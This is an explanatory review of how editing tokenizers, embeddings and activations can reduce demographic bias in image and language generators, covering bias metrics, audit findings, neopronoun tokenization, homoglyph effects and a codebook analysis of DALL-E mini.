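# Can editing tokenizers or concept representations reduce bias in generative models?

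## How generators represent people, and where an edit can be made

Generative models fill in details that a request leaves out. A request for "a photo of a doctor" names no gender, race or age, so the model supplies them from patterns in its training data. Language models do the same when they choose a pronoun for an unnamed nurse in a story. If the details are lopsided across many outputs, for example if nine in ten doctors are men, the model shows output bias. A request that names no demographic attribute is called a neutral prompt, and most tests of output bias run the same neutral prompts many times and count how often each group appears.

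Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the wording of prompts (for example, adding "female" to some of them) or by retraining the model on different data. A representation-level edit instead changes the tokens into which the model splits text or images, the internal vectors that stand for concepts, or the weights that link those concepts. Such edits usually take much less computation than full retraining and require nothing from the user. How well an edit works depends on where in the model developers make it and what they want it to achieve.

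### From prompt to picture in a diffusion model

Stable Diffusion, FLUX and many other image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. A text tokenizer first splits a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" into units from a fixed list. It usually keeps a common word such as "doctor" whole and splits a rare word into several units. Each unit has a number that points to a stored vector, called the unit's embedding. A developer can already make an edit at this stage by changing how the tokenizer splits a word or by replacing one unit's embedding.

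The text encoder then revises each vector in light of the others, so "doctor" gets a different embedding in "a photo of a doctor" than in "doctor the accounts". Many generators use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, or T5, which learned from text alone. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this stage as the first entry point for bias. If the encoder places "doctor" close to words for men, all the later stages work from a skewed signal. Developers can edit the finished embedding before it reaches the rest of the model, for instance by removing the part that points towards "male".

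The image is produced by the denoiser, a network that predicts the noise in a half-finished image so that the sampling procedure can remove some of it. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the denoiser through cross-attention. Each part of the developing image produces a query vector, and each word produces a key vector and a value vector. The better a word's key matches the query, the more of that word's value is added to that part of the image. The region that will become a face may draw heavily on "doctor" and take on whatever that word's value vector encodes about gender. This gives developers two more places to make an edit. They can rewrite the weights that produce keys and values, which changes the model permanently, or adjust the activations (the numbers passed between layers) during generation, which leaves the stored model unchanged.

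Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels after the last step. Smith and colleagues suspect that this compression discards fine detail of under-represented groups, such as particular skin tones, but they base this on an analysis of the architecture and do not measure it. They have better evidence that the denoiser can exaggerate a skew in its training data. In one earlier experiment they cite, the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training images.

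The same prompt also gives a different doctor when the starting noise changes, so no single picture can show output bias. Output bias is a skew in the whole distribution of pictures, which an edit has to change.

Newer diffusion models have rearranged some of these parts. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes how FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters, takes in a prompt by two routes. T5 supplies an embedding for each token, and CLIP supplies one pooled embedding for the whole prompt, which adjusts the computation in every block of the network. Text and image run as two parallel streams that attend to each other, and later blocks merge them. Because there is no separate cross-attention module, an edit designed for one has to be made elsewhere. Konovalova and colleagues chose to edit the text stream as it leaves a block. Correcting only the update that the block computes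 would not remove the difference that two prompts with one differing concept already have when they enter the block. In their tests, editing the stream after the block suppressed unwanted concepts at least as well as editing the attention output, and did less damage to other concepts.

### From prompt to picture in a token-based model

The other main kind of generator treats an image roughly as a language model treats a sentence. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination*, set out the standard design. A visual tokenizer has three parts: an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The codebook is a fixed list of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each patch vector u with the nearest entry on the list:

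z = the index k for which ‖u − c_k‖² is smallest

The image is now a grid of whole numbers. Read row by row, a grid of 16 by 16 becomes a sequence of 256 tokens. A second network, the predictor, learns to guess each token from the ones before it and from a condition y, which in a text-to-image system is the prompt:

p(z | y) = p(z₁ | y) × p(z₂ | z₁, y) × … × p(z_N | z₁, …, z_{N−1}, y)

To draw a doctor, the predictor chooses the first visual token at random according to its probabilities, then chooses each later token given the ones before it. The decoder looks up the tokens' codebook vectors and turns them into pixels. Early choices constrain later ones, so once the tokens for a beard are in place, the rest of the picture has to fit them. Jiang and colleagues swapped some tokens in partly finished images and let the predictor continue. The finished images changed more when the replacement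 tokens were further from the originals.

A developer can edit the text side of such a model much as in a diffusion model, and can also change the predictor's activations, its weights or the probabilities from which it samples each token. Edits can also be made to the decoder or the codebook. Researchers have looked for demographic skew in the codebook of DALL-E mini, a small open generator. The image encoder isn't used when the model generates images from text alone, so changing it affects those images only if the developer also retrains the predictor on the new tokens.

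In a unified multimodal model, one predictor produces both text and images as a single stream of tokens. It may therefore be possible to find a concept in text and use it to change images.

### Finding the concept to edit

Many of these edits need a vector that stands for a concept such as "male". The usual recipe is a steering vector, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the standard form. A researcher writes N pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", runs them all through the model and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

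v = (1/N) × Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation for the prompt with the concept and a⁻ the activation for its partner. Whatever the two prompts share (the doctor, the photo) cancels out, and averaging over many pairs removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them. When the model later handles a new prompt, the researcher adds the vector to the activation h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. A positive α pushes outputs towards the concept and a negative one pushes them away. The method needs little data: Konovalova and colleagues used 20 pairs for concrete objects. They also found that reusing the vector from the first denoising step at all later steps worked about as well as computing a separate vector for each step.

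A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment, and then to rebuild the original activations from the few that are active. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and too much activity in the list. Researchers don't have to name a concept before training. People can interpret many of the resulting features, so a researcher can search the list afterwards for one that responds to, say, mentions of women at work. To make an edit, the researcher sets that feature to a new value and adds the resulting change back into the model. This also amounts to adding a vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature was, so switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes steering by sparse autoencoder as harder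 to evaluate than the averaging recipe, and without a clear advantage in comparable settings.

### Measuring the skew

Two measures recur in work on image generators. Representation disparity, which *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) uses, takes every pair of groups, finds the absolute difference between their shares of the images, and averages over the pairs. The deviation ratio, in the form that *RespoDiff* (2025) gives, takes the largest departure of any group's share from an equal share and divides it by the largest departure possible. With C groups it is

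Δ = max |share − 1/C| ÷ (1 − 1/C)

Suppose 90% of the doctors a model generates are men and 10% are women. There is only one pair of groups to compare, so the disparity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The deviation ratio is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, which is also 0.8, and the two measures always agree when there are only two groups.

With more than two groups, the disparity and the deviation ratio differ. If four racial groups have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, three of the six pairs differ by 0.6 and the other three do not differ, so the disparity is 1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.3. The deviation ratio for the same pictures is (0.7 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6, which is twice as large.

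The maximum possible disparity, measured as the average difference between two groups' shares of the pictures, falls as the number of groups rises. The difference between two shares can't exceed their sum. Each of the K groups appears in K − 1 pairs and the shares total 1, so these sums add up to K − 1 across all pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, gives a maximum disparity of 2/K, which is 1 for two groups, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for eight. A model reaches this maximum when all its pictures show the same group.

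*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* reports disparities for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 of 0.67 for gender (two groups), 0.42 for race (four) and 0.21 for gender and race combined (eight). As a share of the maximum possible for that number of groups, the gender disparity is the lowest, at 67% compared with 84% for the other two, even though its raw figure is the highest.

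*HoloFair* (2026) points out that the deviation ratio penalises the disappearance of a group no more than any other change of the same size. The ratio rises as much when the share of women falls from 10% to zero as when it falls from 50% to 40%. It also depends only on the largest departure, so shares of 70/10/10/10 and 70/30/0/0 both score 0.6, although two groups are missing from the second. Disparity rises from 0.3 in the first case to 0.4 in the second.

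Neither measure reaches zero in practice, because random variation counts as skew in both. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* used 60 images per prompt for gender. With that many images, a perfectly balanced generator would still score about 0.1 on average.

Audits commonly use automatic classifiers to label the gender of people in generated images, as *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, or use CLIP, which assigns each image to the description it matches best. A classifier has its own errors and associations. If it labels 10% of women as men and 2% of men as women, an even split is measured as 54% men and 46% women. Using CLIP to judge a generator that also relies on CLIP is riskier, since the two may share the same stereotypes. A classifier's label also describes only appearance. *Strike a POSE* (2026),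 an audit of how generators depict men and women, states that its measure captures the gender a model perceives, not the gender of any person.

Both measures also take an equal split as the target. That choice needs a justification, which Smith and colleagues found the literature largely doesn't give. They describe two common alternatives. One is to match real-world figures such as workforce statistics, and the other is for the model to draw every group equally well, whatever the shares. These targets can require opposite changes. About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women, so a model that drew 70% of nurses as women would draw too many for an equal split and too few to match the workforce.

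Sometimes an equal split is the wrong target. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, which was a men's tournament, and proposes measuring against a reference population that suits the prompt. Developers can also choose a target by judgement. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* trained a model towards 75% young and 25% old faces. Smith and colleagues add that few studies say how close to the target a model must get, which makes it easy to present any reduction in bias as having achieved fairness.

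### Deleting, shifting and balancing

Many editing methods were developed for simpler tasks than balancing, such as deleting a concept. Konovalova and colleagues, for example, used steering to cut detections of nude body parts from 612 to 105 on a set of prompts designed to elicit inappropriate images. Fewer detections are better in that task, but gender requires balance, because a generator that never drew men would be as skewed as one that never drew women. Adding a steering vector with a fixed α differs from both deletion and balancing because it moves every output by the same amount in the same direction.

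An example shows why a fixed shift does not balance the genders. Suppose every picture has a score for how strongly it leans towards "male", and it shows a man when the score is above zero. Within each occupation, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and only the mean differs between occupations. The shift subtracts 1 from every score.

| Occupation | Mean before | Men before | Mean after | Men after |
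|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | +1 | 84% | 0 | 50% |
| Nurse | −1 | 16% | −2 | 2% |
| Carpenter | +2 | 98% | +1 | 84% |

The edit balances men and women among engineers, removes nearly all male nurses, and leaves carpenters with the share of men that engineers had before the edit. The pooled share of men across the three occupations goes from 66% to 45%, which looks close to balanced. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, warn against pooled averages because opposite errors cancel. They also observed that existing steering methods struggle when the aim is equal odds across groups.

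Deletion does not guarantee balance either. Removing all gender information from the occupation's representation would make the three means equal. If they were all zero, each occupation would split evenly between men and women. But the denoiser may still favor one gender when the prompt gives no information about it. If that bias put all three means at +1, 84% of the images for each occupation would show men, even for nurses. Careless deletion could also weaken the model's response to prompts that specify a gender, such as "a photo of a female doctor".

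Balancing takes more information. One option is to shift each occupation by its own amount, which means measuring every occupation first or building an edit that adapts to the prompt. Another is to toss a coin for each picture to choose the direction, then push hard that way. In the example, a push of 4 either way would bring all three occupations to between 50% and 51% men. However, Konovalova and colleagues found that stronger steering removed more of the unwanted concept but also lowered image quality and the match between picture and prompt.

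### How large the skew is now

The open models that researchers usually edit remain heavily skewed towards men on plain occupational prompts. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and classification software labelled 76.4% of them as men. Even for the ten occupations they class as historically female, it labelled 57.6% as men. Women make up 82% of social workers in the United States but only 22% of those that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew. The share of men rose from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in SDXL, then fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. One of the researchers checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 48. Although the check was small, it suggests that labelling errors are unlikely to explain a skew this large. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), men similarly appeared in 73.9% of 134 images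 that the commercial generator Midjourney made without a specified gender.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent commercial models with prompts that name two people and leave open which of them did what. In one prompt, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab with an app, and one of them struggles. A picture counts as stereotyped if the grandfather struggles, counter-stereotyped if the grandson does, and neutral if it is unclear who struggles. The researchers ran 140 such prompts, half in English and half in Korean, and asked for each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. Across four models from OpenAI and Google, 25.9% of photos were stereotyped. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics.

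The table gives simple averages of the individual results for the four models and two languages, so its figures differ slightly from the headline ones.

| Format | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Neutral | Stereotyped, as a share of non-neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Comics contain more stereotypes than photos, mainly because a story has to show who struggled, while a photo can leave it vague. Counter-stereotyped images rise even faster than stereotyped ones, and among images that show who struggled, the stereotyped share is lowest in comics. Readers still see more stereotypes in the comics than in the photos. But the count of stereotyped images depends on both how often images show who struggled and how often they match the stereotype, so an edit could lower the count just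 by making pictures vaguer.

The study's two open models, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, gave neutral images 93.6% of the time, which Park and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to interpret the prompts. The study also needed human labels, because an automatic judge matched them on only 69.5% of the commercial models' images.

Commercial systems also differ from open models in a way that matters for editing, because many of them use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to the image model, and users typically cannot turn this off. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audited this rewriting step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 with 8,960 prompts about everyday situations, most of them set in a named country or region. The rewriting treated scenes in the United States as closest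 to the default and reduced many other places to a few stock images. It added snow and birch trees to prompts about Finland even when the topic was advertising or politics. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77% to 96% of rewritten prompts.

To test whether the rewriting caused stereotyped pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open models that have no rewriting step. Each model drew pictures from both versions, so its own biases affected both sets. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and cobblestones and pubs of Britain, only with the revised prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models added some stereotyped clothing and food even with the original prompts. The main test covered four English-speaking settings and one company's rewriter.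 It concerned culture, so it does not show how much rewriting affects whether doctors are drawn as men or women.

*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on gender from open systems that interpret prompts with a language model. It compared four of these with four generators that use older text encoders and found more demographic skew in the first group. The two groups differ in many other ways, so a second test provides stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the built-in instructions that tell the language model how to read a prompt, the links between occupations and gender in the text embeddings weakened. Replacing the instructions with ones that asked for variety in unspecified attributes reduced the skew in the images.

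A step before the image model can add stereotypes or remove some. If a prompt rewriter has already turned "a photo of a doctor" into a request for a grey-haired man in a white coat, even a perfectly balanced image model will draw the man. So even if an edit works on Stable Diffusion, we won't know how a commercial product will behave until someone tests the whole product.

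## Rare pronouns and look-alike letters: what text tokens do to outputs

Developers usually build the text tokenizer first and then train the model on its tokens. This section covers two cases where tokens affected a model's output: language models that fail to use uncommon pronouns, and image generators that depict a different culture when one letter of the prompt changes.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

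Many language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE), an algorithm described in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm starts with single bytes, which for plain English text are single letters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the sample, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

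Suppose the sample contains "her" ten times, "he" five times, "gem" six times and "xem" once, and the developers allow four merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 15 | he |
| 2 | he + r | 10 | her |
| 3 | e + m | 7 | em |
| 4 | g + em | 6 | gem |

The tokenizer now keeps "he", "her" and "gem" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em", because that pair occurs only once. A model can still read and write "xem", but it has to build the word from pieces that also occur in unrelated words.

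"Xem" is a form of "xe", a neopronoun some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of small open language models, keeps "xe" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em", "xir" into "x" and "ir", and "xirself" into three pieces. The forms of "he" and "she" average 1.2 tokens each, compared with 1.87 for neopronouns.

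### Giving pronouns their own tokens

Ovalle and colleagues tested whether these splits make models worse at using the pronouns. Each test item stated a person's pronouns and then gave a sentence with a gap, such as one where a fan asks Casey for an autograph. The researchers counted how often the model gave the stated pronoun the highest probability among several pronouns in the right grammatical form. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, was right 97% of the time for "he", 72% for "she" and under 1% for "xe". The largest, with 1.4 billion, also scored under 1% for "xe".

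The researchers then added whole tokens for "xe", "xem", "xir" and "xirs", and gave each a random embedding. The model had not yet learned to use these embeddings, so they trained it further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced between 10% and 50% of the pronouns with forms of "xe". They retrained either all the weights or only the token embeddings. They also ran the same training with the original tokens, to separate the effect of the new tokens from the effect of the further training.

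The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the 70-million-parameter model.

| Tokens | Weights retrained | "Xe", 10% replaced | "Xe", 50% replaced | "He", 50% replaced | "She", 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 96.8 | 71.6 |
| Original | All | 14.5 | 14.1 | 93.4 | 85.2 |
| Original | Embeddings only | 16.8 | 18.5 | 83.4 | 65.1 |
| New | All | 37.8 | 26.7 | 96.0 | 88.9 |
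| New | Embeddings only | 53.6 | 58.4 | 77.5 | 58.2 |

Ovalle and colleagues report an improvement from 14.1% to 58.4%, but the two models they compare differ in both their tokens and the part that was retrained. In the runs that retrained embeddings, training with the original tokens raised accuracy from 0.7% to 18.5%, and the new tokens raised it by another 40 percentage points. More examples didn't make up for split tokens. With the original tokens and all weights retrained, the model did no better when half the pronouns were forms of "xe" than when a tenth were.

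A grammar test suggests why the new tokens helped. The researchers gave the model each sentence with and without an extra word before the pronoun, as in "these xe". Before training, the model preferred an ungrammatical version 85% of the time. After full retraining on the 10% data, it did so 89% of the time with the original tokens and 27% with the new ones. The model seems to have learned that "xe" is a pronoun when its forms had their own tokens, but not otherwise.

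The method that worked best for "xe" reduced accuracy on other pronouns, from 96.8% to 77.5% on "he" and from 71.6% to 58.2% on "she". Most of the drop on "he" also occurred with the original tokens, so it came mainly from the training. For "she", the training and the new tokens contributed about equally. Retraining all the weights with the new tokens avoided these drops but helped "xe" much less.

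In larger models the new tokens still helped, but retraining all the weights became more effective for "xe" than retraining only the embeddings. With the 10% data, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 45% after full retraining, compared with 36% when only the embeddings changed. However, full retraining also lowered its score on a set of science questions from 32% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. With the original tokens the score fell to 26%, so again the training caused most of the drop. The smallest models were already close to guessing on some of these general tests, so those tests couldn't show much harm.

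These scores come from models choosing from a list of pronouns, and the study gives only a few examples of free writing. The prompts also state the person's pronouns, so the experiment measures whether a model follows a stated attribute, not whether its outputs are biased on neutral prompts.

### When a whole token helps, and when it doesn't

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, provide broader evidence that giving a word its own token makes models more likely to output it. BPE adds tokens in order and stops at an arbitrary point, so the last few tokens added are much like the first few left out. They compared the probabilities trained models gave words on either side of this cutoff. Having its own token made a word up to 17 times as probable in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million.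 The researchers measured probabilities across ordinary text and did not look at how models portray people.

But keeping a word as a single token can also hurt performance if the same letters are common elsewhere. *GRUFF* (2026), a test of German pronouns, found that models handled the neopronoun "en" much worse than the more unusual "xier", and suggests this is because "en" is also a very common verb ending. Similarly, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models were worst at recognizing Arabic names and other entities when the tokenizer kept them as one token, especially if that token was also an ordinary word. Both studies measured accuracy on set tasks, and neither changed a tokenizer to test the explanation.

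Tokenizers are more likely to represent some groups' first names as single tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked names from Florida voter records against the tokenizers of 12 language models. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 50% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 26% of those associated with women. The figure was 65% for names associated with white men and 12% for names associated with Black women. Differences in frequency and length explained only part of the gap.

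To see whether this matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei paired whole names with split ones that had similar frequency, length and demographic associations. They put each name into a scenario such as a job or fellowship application, then read the probabilities of adjectives like "excellent" and "lacking" from a middle layer. They weighted each adjective from −5 to 5 by how favorable it was to the applicant. Whole names scored higher on average, but only by 0.13 points for fellowships and 0.07 for hiring. By the output layer, the fellowship gap had shrunk and the hiring gap had reversed, so we can't infer from the middle-layer gaps which applicants a model would favor in its answers.

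Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that tokenization causes the gaps, since whole names may also differ in how often the model saw them in training. An earlier study, *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), found that models treated names from different groups unequally even when the names had the same number of tokens. Giving every name a single token is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

Recent models still have trouble with neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) examined text that models generated from sentences containing neopronouns and found that nearly all the models tended to substitute "he" or "she". It did not change any tokens, so we can't tell how much of this comes from splitting neopronouns into several tokens.

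### One foreign letter in an image prompt

The Latin letter "o" and the Greek letter omicron look the same on screen, but computers store them as different characters, so a text encoder receives different input. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) tested such look-alikes, or homoglyphs, in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. When they replaced the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" with its Greek look-alike, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture. Replacing the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a similar Korean or Arabic character changed the faces, clothes and jewelry, although neither "A" nor "of" refers to a culture.

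For a more systematic test, the researchers wrote 30 short prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, such as "A small town". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew ten images from each prompt, with and without an extra foreign letter, using the same starting noise for both. A separate CLIP model then scored how closely each image matched a version of the prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". If s is the score without the letter and s′ the score with it, the effect is

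Relative Bias = average of (s′ − s) ÷ s

A rise from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, would count as 25%. All five letters tested raised the scores. The Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings, the Korean and African letters strongly affected images of people, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall. This kind of score can miss changes that are hard to name, such as a shift in colors, and it depends on what the judging model associates with each culture.

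Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. They suggest that CLIP, which trained mostly on English captions, learned to link each script with a culture from the few captions that contained foreign characters. They measured whether letters from each script were closer to words for the matching culture than Latin letters were. On a scale from −2 to 2, the association was 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Greek and Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for African letters. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association for any of them. Cyrillic had the strongest association in the encoder but the weakest effect on images, so embedding measurements alone would have predicted the images poorly.

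For the repair, they left the tokenizer unchanged and trained a copy of the encoder to meet two conditions: an ordinary prompt should keep its original embedding, and a prompt with a look-alike letter should get the embedding of the same prompt in Latin letters. Training took 500 steps and covered five look-alikes. Afterwards, the letters had almost no effect on the culture depicted. A standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, went from 17.05 to 17.22. That measure used ordinary image captions, so it wouldn't show whether the new encoder had become worse at encoding real Greek or Korean words.

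The effect was weaker in long prompts, and explicit details such as hair color could override it. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the Cyrillic and African letters had almost no effect, while the Korean letter had a stronger effect than before. The repair only makes a prompt with a foreign letter behave like the normal prompt, so if "a photo of an actress" already produces a skewed set of faces, the repaired encoder will produce the same skew.

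### Tokenizers that treat languages more equally

Much of the recent work on fairness in tokenization concerns cost. Companies often charge by the token, and the same content can take far more tokens in one language than in another. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, cite an earlier finding that Burmese needed 11.7 times as many tokens as English in GPT-4's tokenizer.

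Foroutan and colleagues changed how BPE chooses its merges. Before each merge, their parity-aware version finds the language that needs the most tokens for the same translated sentences, then joins the most frequent pair in that language. Inequality in token counts, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality, fell from 0.064 to 0.007 across 30 languages. To check for side effects, they trained three-billion-parameter models from scratch, using a compromise version of the tokenizer that makes half its merges in the ordinary way. Across 22 languages, accuracy rose slightly in 14 and fell slightly in six, mostly within the margin of error.

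Lee and colleagues tested the full parity-aware method on 11 languages used in Southeast Asia and, unlike Foroutan and colleagues, scored text that the models generated. Inequality in token counts fell from 0.220 to 0.028, but translations from English got worse, averaging 11.4 out of 100 compared with 13.4 for ordinary BPE. A tokenizer based on meaningful parts of words produced the best translations, at 14.8, but its token counts were less equal than the parity-aware tokenizer's. It also took more than four times as long to train as the ordinary BPE model. Equal token counts therefore don't guarantee equal or better output, and neither team examined how the models depict people.

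Other recent work focuses more on token counts. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) audits what programming help costs speakers of underserved languages, and *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) compares six tokenizers on parallel text. *TokEval* (2026), a tokenizer evaluation toolkit, states that its fairness measures cover costs and do not directly measure differences in what models can do.

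### Changing the tokens of a trained model

Foroutan, Lee and their colleagues could choose any tokenizer because they trained their models from scratch. In a finished model, every new token needs an embedding that the other layers can use. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports earlier findings that replacing or heavily changing a tokenizer requires extensive further training to avoid a loss of performance. A common shortcut is to start each new embedding as the average of the embeddings of the old tokens it replaces. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reduces the work by training only the new embeddings.

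Further training isn't always necessary. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) builds each new embedding as a mixture of embeddings the model already has, which preserved performance much better than simple averages did. But a model that has hardly ever seen a pronoun would probably still need examples to learn how to use it.

Adding new tokens is also unlikely to reduce the gender bias in images generated from "a photo of a doctor". Tokenizers usually keep "doctor" and "nurse" whole, so there is no split to repair. The link between "doctor" and men is in the embeddings and later layers, and a new token trained on the same data would acquire the same link.

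## DALL-E mini: finding demographic skew in the visual codebook

Some image generators build pictures from tokens, so researchers can count which tokens a model uses. Yang, Shi and colleagues did this for DALL-E mini, a 2021 model, in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025). Their method, CORTEX, finds the codebook entries associated with a concept such as "white doctor", then counts how often they appear when the prompt doesn't mention race.

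There is good evidence that DALL-E mini's pictures are skewed. *Investigating Gender and Racial Biases in DALL-E Mini Images* (Cheong, Abedin et al., 2024) found that the model tended to draw dozens of occupations either only as men (pilots, builders and plumbers, for example) or only as women.

### Scoring tokens with a classifier

CORTEX finds the tokens for a concept by training a classifier to tell concepts apart, then measuring which tokens affect the classifier's output. Taking the most frequent tokens in pictures of the concept would be simpler, but many of those tokens show background, such as the walls and beds in pictures of doctors in a hospital.

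The classifier reads the grid of codebook vectors, not the pixels. Yang and colleagues trained it on images made by the generator itself, so they knew exactly which tokens each image contained. Call the grid E, and the probability that the classifier gives to concept y f_y(E). The gradient of f_y measures how much that probability would change if each number in the grid changed slightly. CORTEX averages the gradient over N copies of the grid, each with a little random noise ε added:

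S = (1/N) × Σ ∇f_y(E + ε)

A token t sits at one position p in the grid and has several numbers there, called channels. Its importance score is the largest gradient among those channels, ignoring the sign:

importance(t, y) = max over channels k of |S(k, p)|

If a token had three channels with gradients of 0.02, −0.31 and 0.10, its score would be 0.31.

Because the score is unsigned, a token that makes a concept less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. When the classifier chooses between two concepts, their probabilities add to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Apart from the random noise, a token therefore gets the same score for "white doctor" as for "Black doctor". The two token sets differ because they come from different images. For each concept, CORTEX takes the n highest-scoring tokens in every training image of that concept, then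 keeps the k codebook entries that appear most often.

Yang and colleagues tested the importance scores on VQGAN, a related generator, using 1,000 categories of animals and objects. They covered the image patches where a category's chosen tokens appeared, then ran ready-made classifiers on the images. Covering about 42 of the 256 patches cut ResNet50's accuracy from 56% to about 10%. Covering the most frequent tokens instead hid more patches, 64, but cut accuracy only to 14%. Another classifier, ViT-B/16, lost less than 10 percentage points either way. The importance scores therefore improve on simply counting tokens, but not by a wide margin.

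### White and Black doctors

To test for racial skew, the researchers used DALL-E mini to generate 10,000 images from each of two prompts, "A white doctor in the hospital" and "A black doctor in the hospital". They trained a classifier on 8,000 images from each prompt and checked it on the rest. They did the same for gender, using prompts for male and female doctors. The race classifier was 99.95% accurate and the gender classifier was 99.7% accurate.

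CORTEX then produced a set of ten tokens for each of the four concepts. The researchers built these sets in three ways, using the top 5, 10 or 20 tokens from each training image. Finally, they generated 2,000 images with DALL-E mini from the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital" and counted how often tokens from each set appeared.

| Tokens taken from each training image | White | Black | Ratio | Male | Female | Ratio |
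|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.80 | 2.35 | 2.0 | 7.37 | 3.27 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.61 | 2.18 | 3.0 | 8.27 | 3.43 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 8.55 | 2.32 | 3.7 | 5.65 | 3.45 | 1.6 |

The figures are average token appearances per image. Yang and colleagues emphasize the largest racial gap, 8.55 against 2.32, and describe the white tokens as nearly four times as frequent. With the top 5 tokens, the ratio is only 2.0. The gender ratio is largest with the top 10 and smallest with the top 20. White and male tokens are more common in every row, but the size of the skew depends heavily on the number of top tokens used, which has nothing to do with the neutral images.

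The ratio also can't be read as the number of white doctors for each Black doctor. Yang and colleagues write that the neutral prompt consistently produces white male doctors, but they didn't count the images by perceived race or gender. If they are right, most of the "Black" and "female" tokens in the table come from pictures of white men. The same codebook entry can presumably show part of a face in one image and part of a coat or wall in another.

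To estimate the share of white doctors, we would also need to know how often the white tokens appear in pictures of each group. Suppose they appear a times per image for white doctors and b times for Black doctors, and that the neutral images are a mixture of the two kinds. The share of white doctors would then be

share = (8.55 − b) ÷ (a − b)

If a were 10 and b were 4, the share would be 76%. If a were 9 and b were 8, it would be 55%. The study doesn't give either number.

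The classifiers' high accuracy doesn't show what the tokens represent either, because a classifier can use any difference between the two sets of pictures. For instance, if the word "white" also made DALL-E mini draw more white coats, the tokens identified as racial could include tokens for coats.

### Cliff's delta

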